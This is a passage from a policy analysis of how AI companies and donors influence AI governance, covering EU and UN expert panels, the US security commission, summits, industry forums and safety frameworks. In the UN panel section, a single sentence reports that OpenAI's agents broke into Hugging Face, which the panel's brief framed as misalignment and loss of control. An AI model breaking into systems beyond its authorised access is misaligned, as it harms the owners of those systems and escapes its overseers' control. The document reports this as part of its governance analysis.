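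Metzinger and others had also written a section on long-term risks, including systems intelligent enough to become independent of people. He thought such scenarios very unlikely but worth attention. Two academics on the panel, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if the section stayed, and the group reduced it to a footnote. *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Haggstrom, 2019) records that Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who had helped him with passages that were later cut, shared Metzinger's disappointment with the result. Industry members may have been glad to see the section go, but they did not have to push for its removal.

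Metzinger's verdict was also more mixed than his phrase "ethics washing" suggests. In the op-ed that popularized the phrase, he wrote that he was not proud of the compromise but that it was "the best in the world on the subject" (reprinted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Expert commentary*). He praised the guidelines again to Klöver and Fanta, who found them unusually concrete about what companies should do.

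In June 2019 the same group, with the same chair, returned to the red lines and recommended a ban on scoring citizens on a mass scale. The AI Act of 2024 bans social scoring, restricts the police's use of live facial recognition and requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines. It does not cover military systems, so autonomous weapons are the only item on Metzinger's list that European AI law does not address. Yet after the Commission published its plans for legislation in February 2020, two ethicists from the group wrote in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had not listened to its own experts.

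So the companies' success in 2019 harmed the public less than it seemed to at the time. Delay may have been the larger effect. The group had stopped discussing legislation in November 2018 to finish the voluntary guidelines, and Klöver and Fanta point out that this gave companies more time without binding rules. But it was the Commission that decided to begin with ethics and leave law until later.

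### An American commission that a court opened

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in August 2018 to advise it and the president. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission. By December 2019, according to the privacy group EPIC, the other members included senior figures from Oracle, Microsoft and the cloud businesses of Amazon and Google. These four, Schmidt and a partner in a venture capital firm made up six of the 15 members. Most of the rest came from universities, research institutes and government.

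During its first year, the commission received more than 100 briefings and held dozens of meetings, all closed to the public. EPIC sued in September 2019. In December, the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that the commission had to release its records on request. In June 2020, in *EPIC v. AI Commission*, the court ruled that the commission also had to announce its meetings and open them to the public, rejecting its argument that it could not be subject to both duties. The judge reasoned that the law on records covers past activity, that the law on advisory committees covers future activity, and that the two complement each other.

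The commission's records show that some of its material came from outside presentations. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) notes that one urged American policymakers to see AI as a direct contest with China, a theme that became central to the commission's advice. That presentation may not have changed anyone's mind, since many people in the Pentagon already saw China as the main rival. Another presentation promoted software for screening job applicants and advised that "reducing time-to-hire is as important as making good decisions".

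The commission wrote one major report before the court opened its meetings and one after. According to EPIC, the earlier report criticised Europe's data protection law and called for greater "government access to data on Americans". The final report, which members approved in March 2021 after a series of public meetings, recommended risk assessments for government AI, an independent auditor and a task force to propose legal limits on the technology. It proposed no limits for Congress to enact immediately and did not endorse a ban on autonomous weapons. Opening the meetings may have helped produce these safeguards, because critics could see drafts and respond to them. But a final report would probably have covered more ground anyway, and a new administration had just taken office.

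The commission was unusually skilled at getting its advice into law. In an email that EPIC (2020) obtained, someone planning an extension of the commission's life wrote that the request had to reach the "Chairman's mark" of the annual defence bill, the version a committee chair puts before members, and that the extra months would allow for "socializing our report" with the incoming administration. Congress granted the extension. The defence act for 2021 contained several of the commission's proposals, including a task force to plan shared computing for AI researchers and a Pentagon steering committee on new technology. The commission said that September that its work had "inspired hundreds of bills", some already law, but this influence is harder to check than the proposals enacted in the defence act.

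Schmidt had invested in the industry that the commission wanted the government to support. He made a handful of direct investments in AI start-ups while chairing the commission, though nothing indicates he broke ethics rules or the law, according to a CNBC story copied by Newsio. He had filed a 38-page financial disclosure, far longer than the other members', but Winters reports that the government withheld all of it from the public, so only officials could check it for conflicts. *Working the Refs*, by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group critical of large technology companies, argues that Schmidt and people close to him also helped shape the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking, and that his investments stood to benefit.

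Stigler would have expected an industry to seek subsidies and research budgets. Carpenter's test for capture requires more evidence, because Congress may have wanted to spend the money for reasons of defence. Leaders of both parties in Congress chose members, which is also slight evidence against capture. When the commission closed in October 2021, Schmidt and two of its other leaders founded a private successor. His own fund pays for it, and it has dismissed protective AI regulation as "virtue signaling".

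The president's current science advisers come even more heavily from business. In January 2025 President Trump re-established the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, with up to 24 members and his science adviser and AI adviser as co-chairs. The first 13 members, announced in March 2026, were nearly all founders, executives or investors. They included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Safra Catz of Oracle, who had served on Schmidt's commission. Trump chose them all, which makes them less likely to contradict one another or him. In the Krishna and Morgan model, advisers with the same bias add little to what one of them could tell the president. Still, Meta buys Nvidia's chips, and the two companies may well disagree about export controls.

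### Independent experts and a code that companies could refuse to sign

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that make general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, but leaves much of the detail to a voluntary code of practice. The code creates no new obligations, as the law firm Paul, Weiss explains, and gives companies that sign it a way to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's AI Office gave the drafting to 13 independent experts who led four working groups, including Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal. They wrote three drafts and a final version, which the Commission published in July 2025.

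*How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) reports that nearly 1,000 stakeholders took part in the Code of Practice process. Google complained to the Commission that others "heavily outweighed" the developers, which was true of the number of participants. A lobbying paper filed with the German parliament, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, described the working groups as "led by members of civil society".

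*Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and the German organisation LobbyControl, found that the chairs held special workshops for companies that make AI models. Fifteen of the invited companies, nearly half, were American. The roughly 350 other organisations joined large online meetings, where they could not write comments and could speak only if they had a slot. They sent questions in advance and voted on one another's, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Sources told the investigators that the other participants never received the minutes of the company workshops, despite a commitment to share them. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft.

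The text moved towards the companies between the second draft and the third.

| Subject | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that companies must assess | A risk "for potential consideration" |
| Training data bought or obtained from others | "Copyright due diligence" | "Reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" |
| Output that infringes copyright | A prohibition on infringing uses of the model | "Reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk |

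Google and Microsoft had both asked for the change on discrimination, in identical wording, in confidential papers that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained. This is the kind of evidence Carpenter and Moss ask for, but it is incomplete. The companies sent the papers to EU member states, and the investigation does not trace them to the experts who drafted the text, although the workshops gave companies an easy way to make the same request in person.

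The experts presented the third draft as a streamlined text with refined commitments, but the AI Act offers a better defence of taking discrimination off the compulsory list. It defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and small models can discriminate too. A careful lawyer could have made the change on that basis without hearing from Google, although the same definition refers to harm to fundamental rights, which could have justified keeping discrimination on the list. The final code names four risks that companies signing its safety chapter must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also consider whether their models pose other systemic risks, including to fundamental rights. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and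 colleagues, treats this as protection for human rights becoming optional, which fairly describes the direction of change but understates how much protection remained.

Contractors are a less visible part of the process. The AI Office hired a consortium to organise it, and insiders said the consortium's staff also reviewed or summarised participants' written comments. Whoever summarises hundreds of comments can make an objection look common or rare. Corporate Europe Observatory found that all three consortium partners had ties to the developers. One partner, the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), also helps run the Brookings forum for officials and offers corporate members "input on CEPS research priorities" for €15,000 to €30,000 a year. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management at the University of Vaasa, told the investigators that such ties do not automatically amount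 to a conflict of interest but could be politically problematic. The two campaign groups took the matter to the European Ombudswoman in June 2025, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

Pressure also came from governments. Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, reported in late April, after the third draft was out, that the American mission to the EU had written to the Commission to object to the code. By 2025 the Commission's own priorities had also shifted towards cutting red tape and making Europe more competitive, and the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), judged that this put the code in a difficult political position. Government pressure and the Commission's new priorities may therefore have contributed to the softer wording, along with the workshops.

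After March, the code's copyright rules became stricter in one respect and weaker in another, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The final version required companies to obey machine-readable signals by which authors reserve their rights, where the third draft had asked only for "best efforts", but it weakened a duty to avoid pirate websites. The trade association CCIA Europe said the code still placed "a disproportionate burden" on developers (*AI Act*, 2025). Meta refused to sign it. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others did, and the Commission and the member states' AI Board approved it in August, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*.

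### The committee that writes the AI Act's standards

The code covers general-purpose models. For "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the Act relies on technical standards. CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards bodies, set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in 2021 to write them. Once the Commission accepts a standard and cites it in the EU's official journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements.

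National standards bodies send delegations to the committee and vote on the drafts. Experts in working groups write the drafts, and their employers usually pay for their time. In January 2025 the campaign group that later investigated the code counted 143 members and found that 55 per cent worked for companies or consultancies. Birhane and colleagues cite several investigations that found outsized industry influence over European standards. A company majority is weaker evidence of undue influence here than on an ethics panel, because much of the work requires people who build and test AI systems. The majority matters most where a standard settles a question of value in technical language. For example, engineers who set how much worse a system may perform for one ethnic group than for another before it fails a test have to decide how much unfairness the law permits.

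The committee missed the Commission's April 2025 deadline for the standards. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC let small groups finish the most delayed drafts and allowed a standard to be published after one favourable round of national voting, without the usual second round. These changes reduce delay, but fewer people write the drafts and there is one less chance to object, which is hardest on consumer groups with few staff. By the end of October, only one of the main drafts, on how companies manage quality, had gone out for public comment. In November, the Commission cited the missing standards as a reason to propose postponing the high-risk duties, in most cases by up to 16 months, so companies can benefit from delay in the committee even if none of them causes it.

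### Whether an independent chair changed the outcome

The code of practice was stricter in some ways than the documents of the two panels with chairs from industry. It calls for developers to assess specific dangers and report on them to a regulator. Under the 2019 guidelines, companies were to weigh concerns, and the American commission mostly recommended spending. But only the code had a statute behind it, so the comparison is weak evidence of the chairs' influence.

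The changes between drafts are more informative, and they suggest that having independent experts draft the code helped less than critics of company chairs might hope. The third draft still gave developers much of what they had asked for on discrimination and copyright, probably because they could refuse to sign. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that without the developers' signatures the code would be "a joke", so the drafters had to offer "enough to get them to sign". In the example with the scale from 0 to 10, the companies were the members who wanted the least, and an independent chair who wants a 7 still needs their consent.

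Academics on the 2019 expert group also used the threat to leave successfully, because the Commission could not easily publish ethics guidelines that well-known ethicists had disowned. Reporters Without Borders walked out of the talks on the code, but it had less leverage since it was not a potential signatory. Developers lose some of their leverage when the law binds them anyway. Companies that stay out of the code must still obey the AI Act, which may be why the code's final text kept duties that the industry was still attacking on the day of publication.

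An independent chair did not guarantee openness either. The experts who drafted the code answered to the AI Office, yet the other participants did not receive the record of what developers told these experts in the special workshops. Schmidt's commission eventually held public meetings and released thousands of pages because a court ordered it to.

### Conflicts of interest on the United Nations panel

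The United Nations tried to secure independence through its choice of members. In February 2026, the General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI from a list by the Secretary-General. More than 2,600 people had applied. According to the UN's *FAQ*, members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose financial, professional and personal interests, and the UN does not review or approve their findings. The panel elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Company employees are far from a majority, though CTV News reported that the members include a senior director at Google DeepMind and a scientist at a Microsoft laboratory.

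Work for state-owned firms can also create conflicts of interest. Ukraine abstained in the vote on appointments to the UN's AI panel, partly because it said the expert nominated by Russia helped to manage a large state-owned bank, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. CFR, an American foreign policy think tank, pointed out that the resolution founding the panel did not specify how the panel would set its rules of procedure. At the UN's climate panel, a plenary of governments decides such rules, including those on conflicts of interest.

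The first report of the UN Scientific Panel on AI, in July 2026, listed the panel's donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund financed by technology wealth. It gave no amounts or conditions and included no declarations of interests by individual members. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, criticised these omissions but said they were "not evidence of capture". They noted that the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps them confidential and has a committee review them.

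On 25 September the British news site Byline Times went further, reporting that the panel has close ties to donors who financed companies it has assessed, and naming OpenAI and Anthropic as the companies (Ahmed, 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*). In response, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Under its procedures, described in *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026), officials assessed members' declarations before nomination and agreed on remedies where necessary, including having a member step aside from some work. An acknowledged conflict is a reason to check someone's work but does not show that the work is biased. To check it, outsiders would need to know which members stepped aside from which subjects.

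The panel's first thematic brief, published that same week, is a useful test because it was about OpenAI, whose agents had broken into Hugging Face. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the brief treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery about the model, and that it focused on loss of control and gave too little attention to liability. That framing could suit OpenAI, because it presents the incident as a shared scientific problem rather than as grounds for a lawsuit. But the brief also attributed the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices", and the panel could have picked another subject if it had been eager to please OpenAI's investors.

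Dignum, who co-wrote both critiques, threatened to leave the European group in 2019 over its section on long-term risks. Bengio has warned about such risks for years. Their disagreement is an old one between academics, and donor funding isn't needed to explain either position. It does show how much depends on who selects the experts. Bengio has led work on the EU's code, chaired the International AI Safety Report for the British government, sat on the scientific panel that advises on the AI Act, and co-chaired the UN's panel. Kahl, who makes no allegation against him, observes that these appointments may reflect independent judgements, or later bodies may have relied on earlier ones. If four panels reach similar conclusions about which AI risks matter most, an official who counts them as four separate opinions may be counting some of the same people more than once.

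## AI summits and the associations that AI companies founded

Governments organise the international AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, and companies attend as guests. Although industry doesn't convene these summits, developers made promises there that resemble duties they now have by law. At investor events such as the Hill and Valley Forum, government officials are the guests. In associations such as the Frontier Model Forum, AI companies mostly talk to one another and then publish documents that regulators can use.

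### Guests and texts at four summits

| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | United Kingdom | South Korea, with the UK | France, with India | India |
| Guests | 27 visiting governments, 40 industry bodies, 46 academic and civil society bodies, 7 multilateral bodies | Leaders of ten countries and the EU, ministers from a larger group, AI developers | More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries | Hundreds of thousands of people, with over 100 countries represented |
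| Theme | Safety of frontier AI | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | "Action", including jobs and AI in the public interest | "Impact", including growth and wider access |
| Main text | Bletchley Declaration | Seoul Declaration, ministerial statement and company commitments | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | New Delhi Declaration |
| Government signatories | 28 countries and the EU | Ten countries and the EU for the declaration, 27 nations for the ministerial statement | About 60 | 86 countries and two international organisations at first, 91 in all later |
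| Who held back | None of the invited governments | China, from the ministerial statement | United States and United Kingdom | Not the United States, China or the UK |

The guest list for Bletchley, in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), included more industry bodies than visiting governments. Half of the 40 industry bodies were American, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). The government's categories were loose. The Technology Innovation Institute, an Abu Dhabi laboratory that builds its own models, was listed under academia and civil society, though it signed the Seoul commitments as a developer six months later. Apollo Research, which tests other developers' models for dangerous behaviour, was listed under industry. The list included no trade unions or consumer associations.

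The list of attendees does not show who paid. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. According to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), it expects to spend nearly 6 million francs and has already barred sponsors from influencing the summit's direction, official agenda or political results. Sponsors of the Attorney General Alliance, by contrast, could suggest speakers and working groups. The Swiss rule may restrict sponsors less at the many preliminary events, since these are not part of the official agenda.

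### Why the summits moved from safety to investment

At Bletchley, governments announced what the UK government (2023) called a shared understanding of the opportunities and risks of frontier AI. In Seoul, leaders of countries including Australia and the United States signed a declaration (Australian government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024), and ministers addressed innovation and inclusivity as well as safety. At the end of the meeting, the UK government reported that ministers from 27 nations had also agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, such as AI helping people build biological or chemical weapons.

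They had not agreed on any thresholds by the Paris summit, where President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in France. In New Delhi, India secured more than $250 billion in infrastructure pledges, according to Outlook Business' *AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes with 88 Nations & Organisations* (2026). *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) lists the seven pillars of the New Delhi Declaration, which still include secure and trusted systems, alongside economic growth, science and wider access to AI resources. But the declaration contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026).

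Changes of government explain only part of the shift. Britain's Conservatives, who started the series, lost office in July 2024, and Donald Trump returned to the White House three weeks before the Paris summit. His vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had come to talk about opportunity and not safety. The change in Washington explains the American refusal to sign in Paris quite well. But the French had already named their event the "AI Action Summit" by May 2024, when the UK government used the name in announcing the company commitments from Seoul. The Trump administration also signed in New Delhi, as Brookings notes, after refusing the Paris text. So did Britain's Labour government, which had complained that the Paris statement contained too little on national security and too little practical detail on global governance, almost the opposite of Vance's objection.

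Competition between states fits more of the evidence. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes India's ambition to be a counterweight to the United States and China. According to Brookings, what the American delegation brought to New Delhi included new ways to finance exports of American chips and models, and a "Tech Corps" to help foreign countries use them. Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister in charge of the Geneva summit, told a preliminary event in September 2026 that the main aim was to show that Switzerland offers the best basis for investing in AI projects, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026). A host with that aim has reason to put investors on the stage whichever party is in power.

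The case for company pressure is weaker, at least if it means lobbying at the summits. Companies had already attended Bletchley in large numbers, and they made their strictest promises in Seoul. There is some evidence of company pressure outside the summits, though. Weeks after Bletchley, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. The French developer Mistral had lobbied against such rules with the help of its adviser Cédric O, France's former digital minister.

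Competition between states also gives companies influence without lobbying. A government that hopes to close its summit by announcing billions in new data centres will hesitate to open with restrictions on the firms that would build them. Company pressure and competition between states then produce the same agenda, and only drafts of a declaration with the companies' comments could distinguish their effects.

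The companies' promises changed along with the governments' texts. In Seoul, developers agreed to hold back a model if they could not make it safe enough. In New Delhi, leading developers endorsed two voluntary commitments that the Indian government announced, one to share aggregated data on how people use AI and the other to improve the testing of models in more languages and cultures (Fortune, 2026). Both are useful, especially in India, but neither would require a company to delay a product.

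### A podcast launches the American AI Action Plan

On 23 July 2025, President Trump launched his AI Action Plan at "Winning the AI Race", a half-day event near the White House. The hosts were the Hill and Valley Forum and All-In, a podcast by four technology investors. One of the four, David Sacks, was also Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. *Silicon Valley's elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump's AI Action Plan* (Goldman, 2025) describes an audience of several hundred watching Sacks and his co-hosts go through the plan and interview guests such as Vice President Vance and Nvidia's Jensen Huang.

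All-In first planned to host the event alone. It asked potential sponsors for $1 million each in return for access to a private reception and other events, according to The New York Times' *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends* (2025). Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, didn't want the administration to appear to endorse the podcast and called for a co-host, two people who knew about the event told the newspaper. Visa and the New York Stock Exchange sponsored it, and the organisers would not disclose what the sponsors paid. Sacks's spokeswoman said that All-In lost money on the event and that no VIP reception took place.

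The sponsorship pitch is good evidence that someone thought access to the president's circle was worth $1 million, but poor evidence of who wrote the plan. The hosts' announcement, in Whom You Know's *President Donald J. Trump to Deliver Keynote Address* (2025), named Sacks as a principal author. Goldman credits him and Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser and former venture capitalist. But Dean Ball, who had criticised the Future of Privacy Forum's work with state legislators, says in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan* that he "held the pen" for most of the process. The accounts are compatible if Sacks and Krishnan directed the work and Ball wrote the text.

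The timing of Ball's work matters more than the credits. He joined the White House science office in mid-April 2025, according to MeriTalk, and he recalls that by late April the draft was about 75 per cent similar to the published plan. Most of the text therefore existed almost three months before the event, so nothing said there could have shaped it. Ball also says he had done most of his research for the plan before he entered government, which makes his earlier work a better place to look for the origins of its ideas than the event's guest list.

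Between April and July, Ball sent each agency only the recommendations that concerned it and related ones on the same objective. White House offices saw the whole plan about a month before publication, and agencies saw it just before it was published. He wanted to avoid leaks and delay, but the procedure also gave officials outside the White House little chance to point out what was missing.

Public comments are a better test of industry influence. The White House received about 10,000 comments, including 755 from organisations. IAPP compared those 755 with the final plan.

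| What the organisations' comments covered | What the plan did |
|---|---|
| Data centres and energy, a frequent request | Adopted it, and went further on permits and environmental rules |
| Training in AI skills, a frequent request | Adopted it |
| Opposition to "woke AI", raised by only a few organisations | Made it a top priority |
| Copyright in training data, a common concern | Left it out |
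| A national privacy law, a common request | Left it out |
| Safeguards for high-risk uses, a common request | Included only slight measures |

Trump signed three executive orders at the launch. Two of them, on data centre permits and exports of American AI, covered subjects that Associated Press reporters had identified as familiar requests from the technology lobby (O'Brien and Swenson (2025), in *Trump’s ‘AI Action Plan’ to mix tech industry wishlist with culture war*). The third, on "woke AI", owed more to Trump's political allies. The orders on permits and exports are consistent with industry influence, but officials who wanted faster growth could have reached the same position without it. The evidence on copyright is also mixed. The plan left out both the protection for creators that nearly all of the more than 9,000 individual commenters wanted and the broad right to train on copyrighted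 work that OpenAI and Google had requested. Trump's speech was closer to the companies' view than the plan was.

The New York Times found stronger signs of influence in private meetings. In White House discussions, Sacks had repeated Huang's arguments for selling American chips abroad. In July, the two men made their case to Trump in the Oval Office, and before the meeting ended, Trump cleared Nvidia to sell its chips to China. Sacks's spokeswoman said he had formed his views by talking to many people, not just Huang.

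The event mattered mainly because it helped the administration carry out the plan. Ball says a speech by the president is one of the best deadlines in government, because the document "has to be ready". Five cabinet secretaries took part, and in the weeks afterwards more officials asked Ball's office for advice because they wanted to help implement the plan. The event also let the administration and its hosts frame the plan as a race with China. The day before, 95 groups, including labour unions, parents' groups and privacy advocates, had signed a resolution opposing an industry-driven AI policy. Amba Kak, who helped lead that effort, predicted that the White House would respond "But what about China?" to questions about jobs, water or children.

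### The Frontier Model Forum and the Partnership on AI

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, a few months before the Bletchley summit. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Membership is for companies that build the most advanced models. The forum publishes guidance on testing and safeguards, supports research, and since 2025 has given members a formal way to warn one another about vulnerabilities and threats.

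The Frontier Model Forum's work on biological risk shows how an association can supply regulators with categories. Its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) distinguishes several ways to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, in a section headed "Current consensus on biosafety thresholds". A capability threshold depends on what the model can do, such as helping a novice make a known pathogen. A risk threshold is a number for the likelihood or severity of harm. A compute threshold depends on the computing power used to train the model.

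Officials can use distinctions such as compute and capability thresholds to write rules. These distinctions are not obviously biased, but the choice among them affects companies differently. A regulator can check a compute threshold from a few figures, while a capability threshold requires tests that the developer usually designs and runs. Agreement among members of an industry forum is limited evidence that a threshold is right, because they share an interest in rules they find acceptable.

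The Partnership on AI is older than the Frontier Model Forum and has a broader membership. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded it in 2016, and it admits universities, charities and news organisations as well as companies. It has published guidance on labelling AI-generated media and on releasing large models safely. At the Bletchley summit, the British government listed the Partnership under civil society and the Forum under industry. The civil society label is generous, since the largest technology companies created the Partnership and have helped to fund it.

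Mixed membership gives the Partnership on AI a better chance of hearing from advisers with opposing views, but companies may not act on the advice. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned in 2020 and said it had not found that the partnership changed its corporate members' attitudes. Although this is one dissatisfied member's judgement, it points to a limit of both associations, which cannot make companies follow their guidance.

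### How a company safety policy became a legal duty

Frontier safety frameworks have followed the clearest path from company practice to law. In these documents, developers explain how they will test their models for severe dangers, what results would be alarming, and which safeguards they would then need before going further. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the first ones to September 2023. Companies did not develop the idea alone, since METR, a non-profit research group that tests AI models, had promoted it while still part of the Alignment Research Center.

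In Seoul, 16 developers agreed to publish such frameworks before the Paris summit. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), required each company to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it chose them, and refrain from developing or deploying a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. Companies were to seek input from governments "as appropriate" but did not need anyone's approval. Amazon called the commitments in many ways the culmination of a multi-year effort (AWSInsider, 2024). This suggests that for some signatories the commitments confirmed work already under way.

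Not every company kept its promise to publish a safety framework. Four more companies joined later, and when 20 had signed up, METR counted 12 published frameworks. There was already reason to doubt the companies' promises at the time of the Seoul summit. At Bletchley, four leading developers had agreed to let governments test models before release, but three had not given Britain's institute access by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

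| Date | Document | Who decides how much risk is too much | What happens if a company ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | First company frameworks | The company | Public criticism |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | The company, with outside input | Public criticism |
| July 2025 | EU code of practice | The company, for risks that include four compulsory ones | It must show in another way that it complies with the AI Act |
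| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | The company, within a legal definition of catastrophic risk | A fine of up to $1 million per violation |

The EU code, which independent experts drafted, added outside scrutiny by requiring signatories to give their frameworks to the AI Office and, in most cases, to let independent evaluators test their models. California's law requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

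Governments learned from this practice. In 2023 no regulator had a tested procedure for deciding when a model had become too dangerous, but developers and groups such as METR had begun to build one. A published framework also helps outsiders. An attorney general can compare what a company promised with what it did, which is much easier than proving that a model was unsafe.

Companies are more credible on how to measure danger than on how much of it the public should accept, but the laws have mostly left both decisions to them. Companies can also loosen their commitments later. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic, which had published the first safety framework, dropped its commitment to stop training more capable models unless it could have adequate safeguards ready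 in advance. California's law permits such changes as long as the company publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, a less strict bill that Anthropic supported. Critics who allege corrosive capture can point to SB 1047 as a stricter rule that companies openly opposed, but they would still have to show that this opposition influenced Newsom's decision and that SB 1047 would have served the public better.

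SB 53 also requires developers to explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum is an obvious source of this consensus, so companies can help write the guidance that officials later use to judge them. The law also mentions national and international standards, which would give officials an independent basis for judgment if governments set firm ones. The shared thresholds that 27 nations agreed to develop in Seoul could have been a start.

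## Company and donor funding of think tanks and policy research

Readers of a best-practice document from the Frontier Model Forum can see which companies are behind it. A think-tank report is harder to judge, because its authors may have no stake in the subject while their funders do. AI companies fund such research, and so do wealthy donors who want governments to take the dangers of AI more seriously. Some of those donors have personal and financial ties to one of the companies.

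### How a grant reaches an official

In 2014 Florida's utility commission was reconsidering how much energy electricity companies should help their customers save. One of the companies, Florida Power and Light, doubled its donations to the state branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. The branch then filed comments that copied the company's lobbying material word for word. The commission cited those comments when it cut its energy-saving goals by 90 per cent. The branch's director later said it had been clear that the money depended on supporting the utilities. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) retells this case from the *New York Times*. The case is unusual because every step from the grant to the ruling is on record.

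In another of their cases, the charitable foundation of the oil company Mobil explained most of the grants in its 1994 budget under the heading "Benefits to Mobil". The foundation proposed $12,500 for the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, which it credited with influencing clean-air legislation on toxic emissions and expected to be influential again. Mobil liked the centre's work and wanted more of it, and nothing in the entry suggests that it wanted the centre to change a finding.

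Florida Power and Light paid for a conclusion, while Mobil chose which scholars to fund. Scholars funded this way can truthfully say that nobody told them what to write. But a grant pays for the time to research and write a report, and the report gets its author invited to brief a committee's staff. Officials who cite the report may never learn that a scholar with a different approach had no money to write one.

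Companies sometimes also cite the research they fund. Eric Schmidt, who later chaired the American commission on AI and security, once answered written questions from Congress about whether Google was a monopoly. He cited a paper in Google's defence without mentioning that Google had paid for it, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Google Academics Inc* (2017).

### What happened to comments after a donation

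Bertrand and colleagues tested whether such cases are part of a wider pattern. American foundations must list grants above $5,000 on public tax forms. The researchers matched grants from large companies' foundations with comments that companies and non-profits sent to federal agencies between 2003 and 2016. Their data cover 892 companies, about 11,000 non-profits that had received a grant from at least one company's foundation, and nearly 70,000 comments.

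The researchers first looked at whether a company and a non-profit commented on the same rule. Most pairs never do, since an aircraft maker and a food bank, for example, have few rules in common. Across all possible pairs and years, it happened in 0.175 per cent of cases. In the year of a donation or the year after, the rate was 0.133 percentage points higher, an increase of 76 per cent. This estimate compares each pair with itself at other times, so it does not simply reflect drug companies giving to medical charities. When the researchers also allowed for how active each organisation was in a particular year, the increase was 46 per cent. In this stricter test, donations made the year after a comment were not associated with commenting on the same rule. If a shared interest in the subject explained the whole increase, later donations should have shown the association too.

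The next test used software to compare the wording of non-profits' and donors' comments, giving more weight to rare words. After a donation, a non-profit's comment was closer to the donor's than was usual for that pair, by 6.1 per cent of a standard deviation. The shift is small, and the statistical evidence for it is weak. It was 3.2 per cent of a standard deviation in a comparison within similar topics, industries and types of non-profit.

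In one example, Bank of America gave $150,000 in 2010 to the Greenlining Institute, which works to improve poor and minority families' access to credit. The following year, both objected to a proposed rule on risky mortgages, arguing that high down payments would keep people from buying homes. Bertrand and colleagues do not accuse either of deception, and Greenlining had good reason of its own to worry about down payments.

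Two comments can also use the same words to argue opposite cases, so the researchers scored how negative each comment was. They found no sign that recent grantees disagreed with their donors more than other non-profits did, but also no sign that they agreed more closely in tone.

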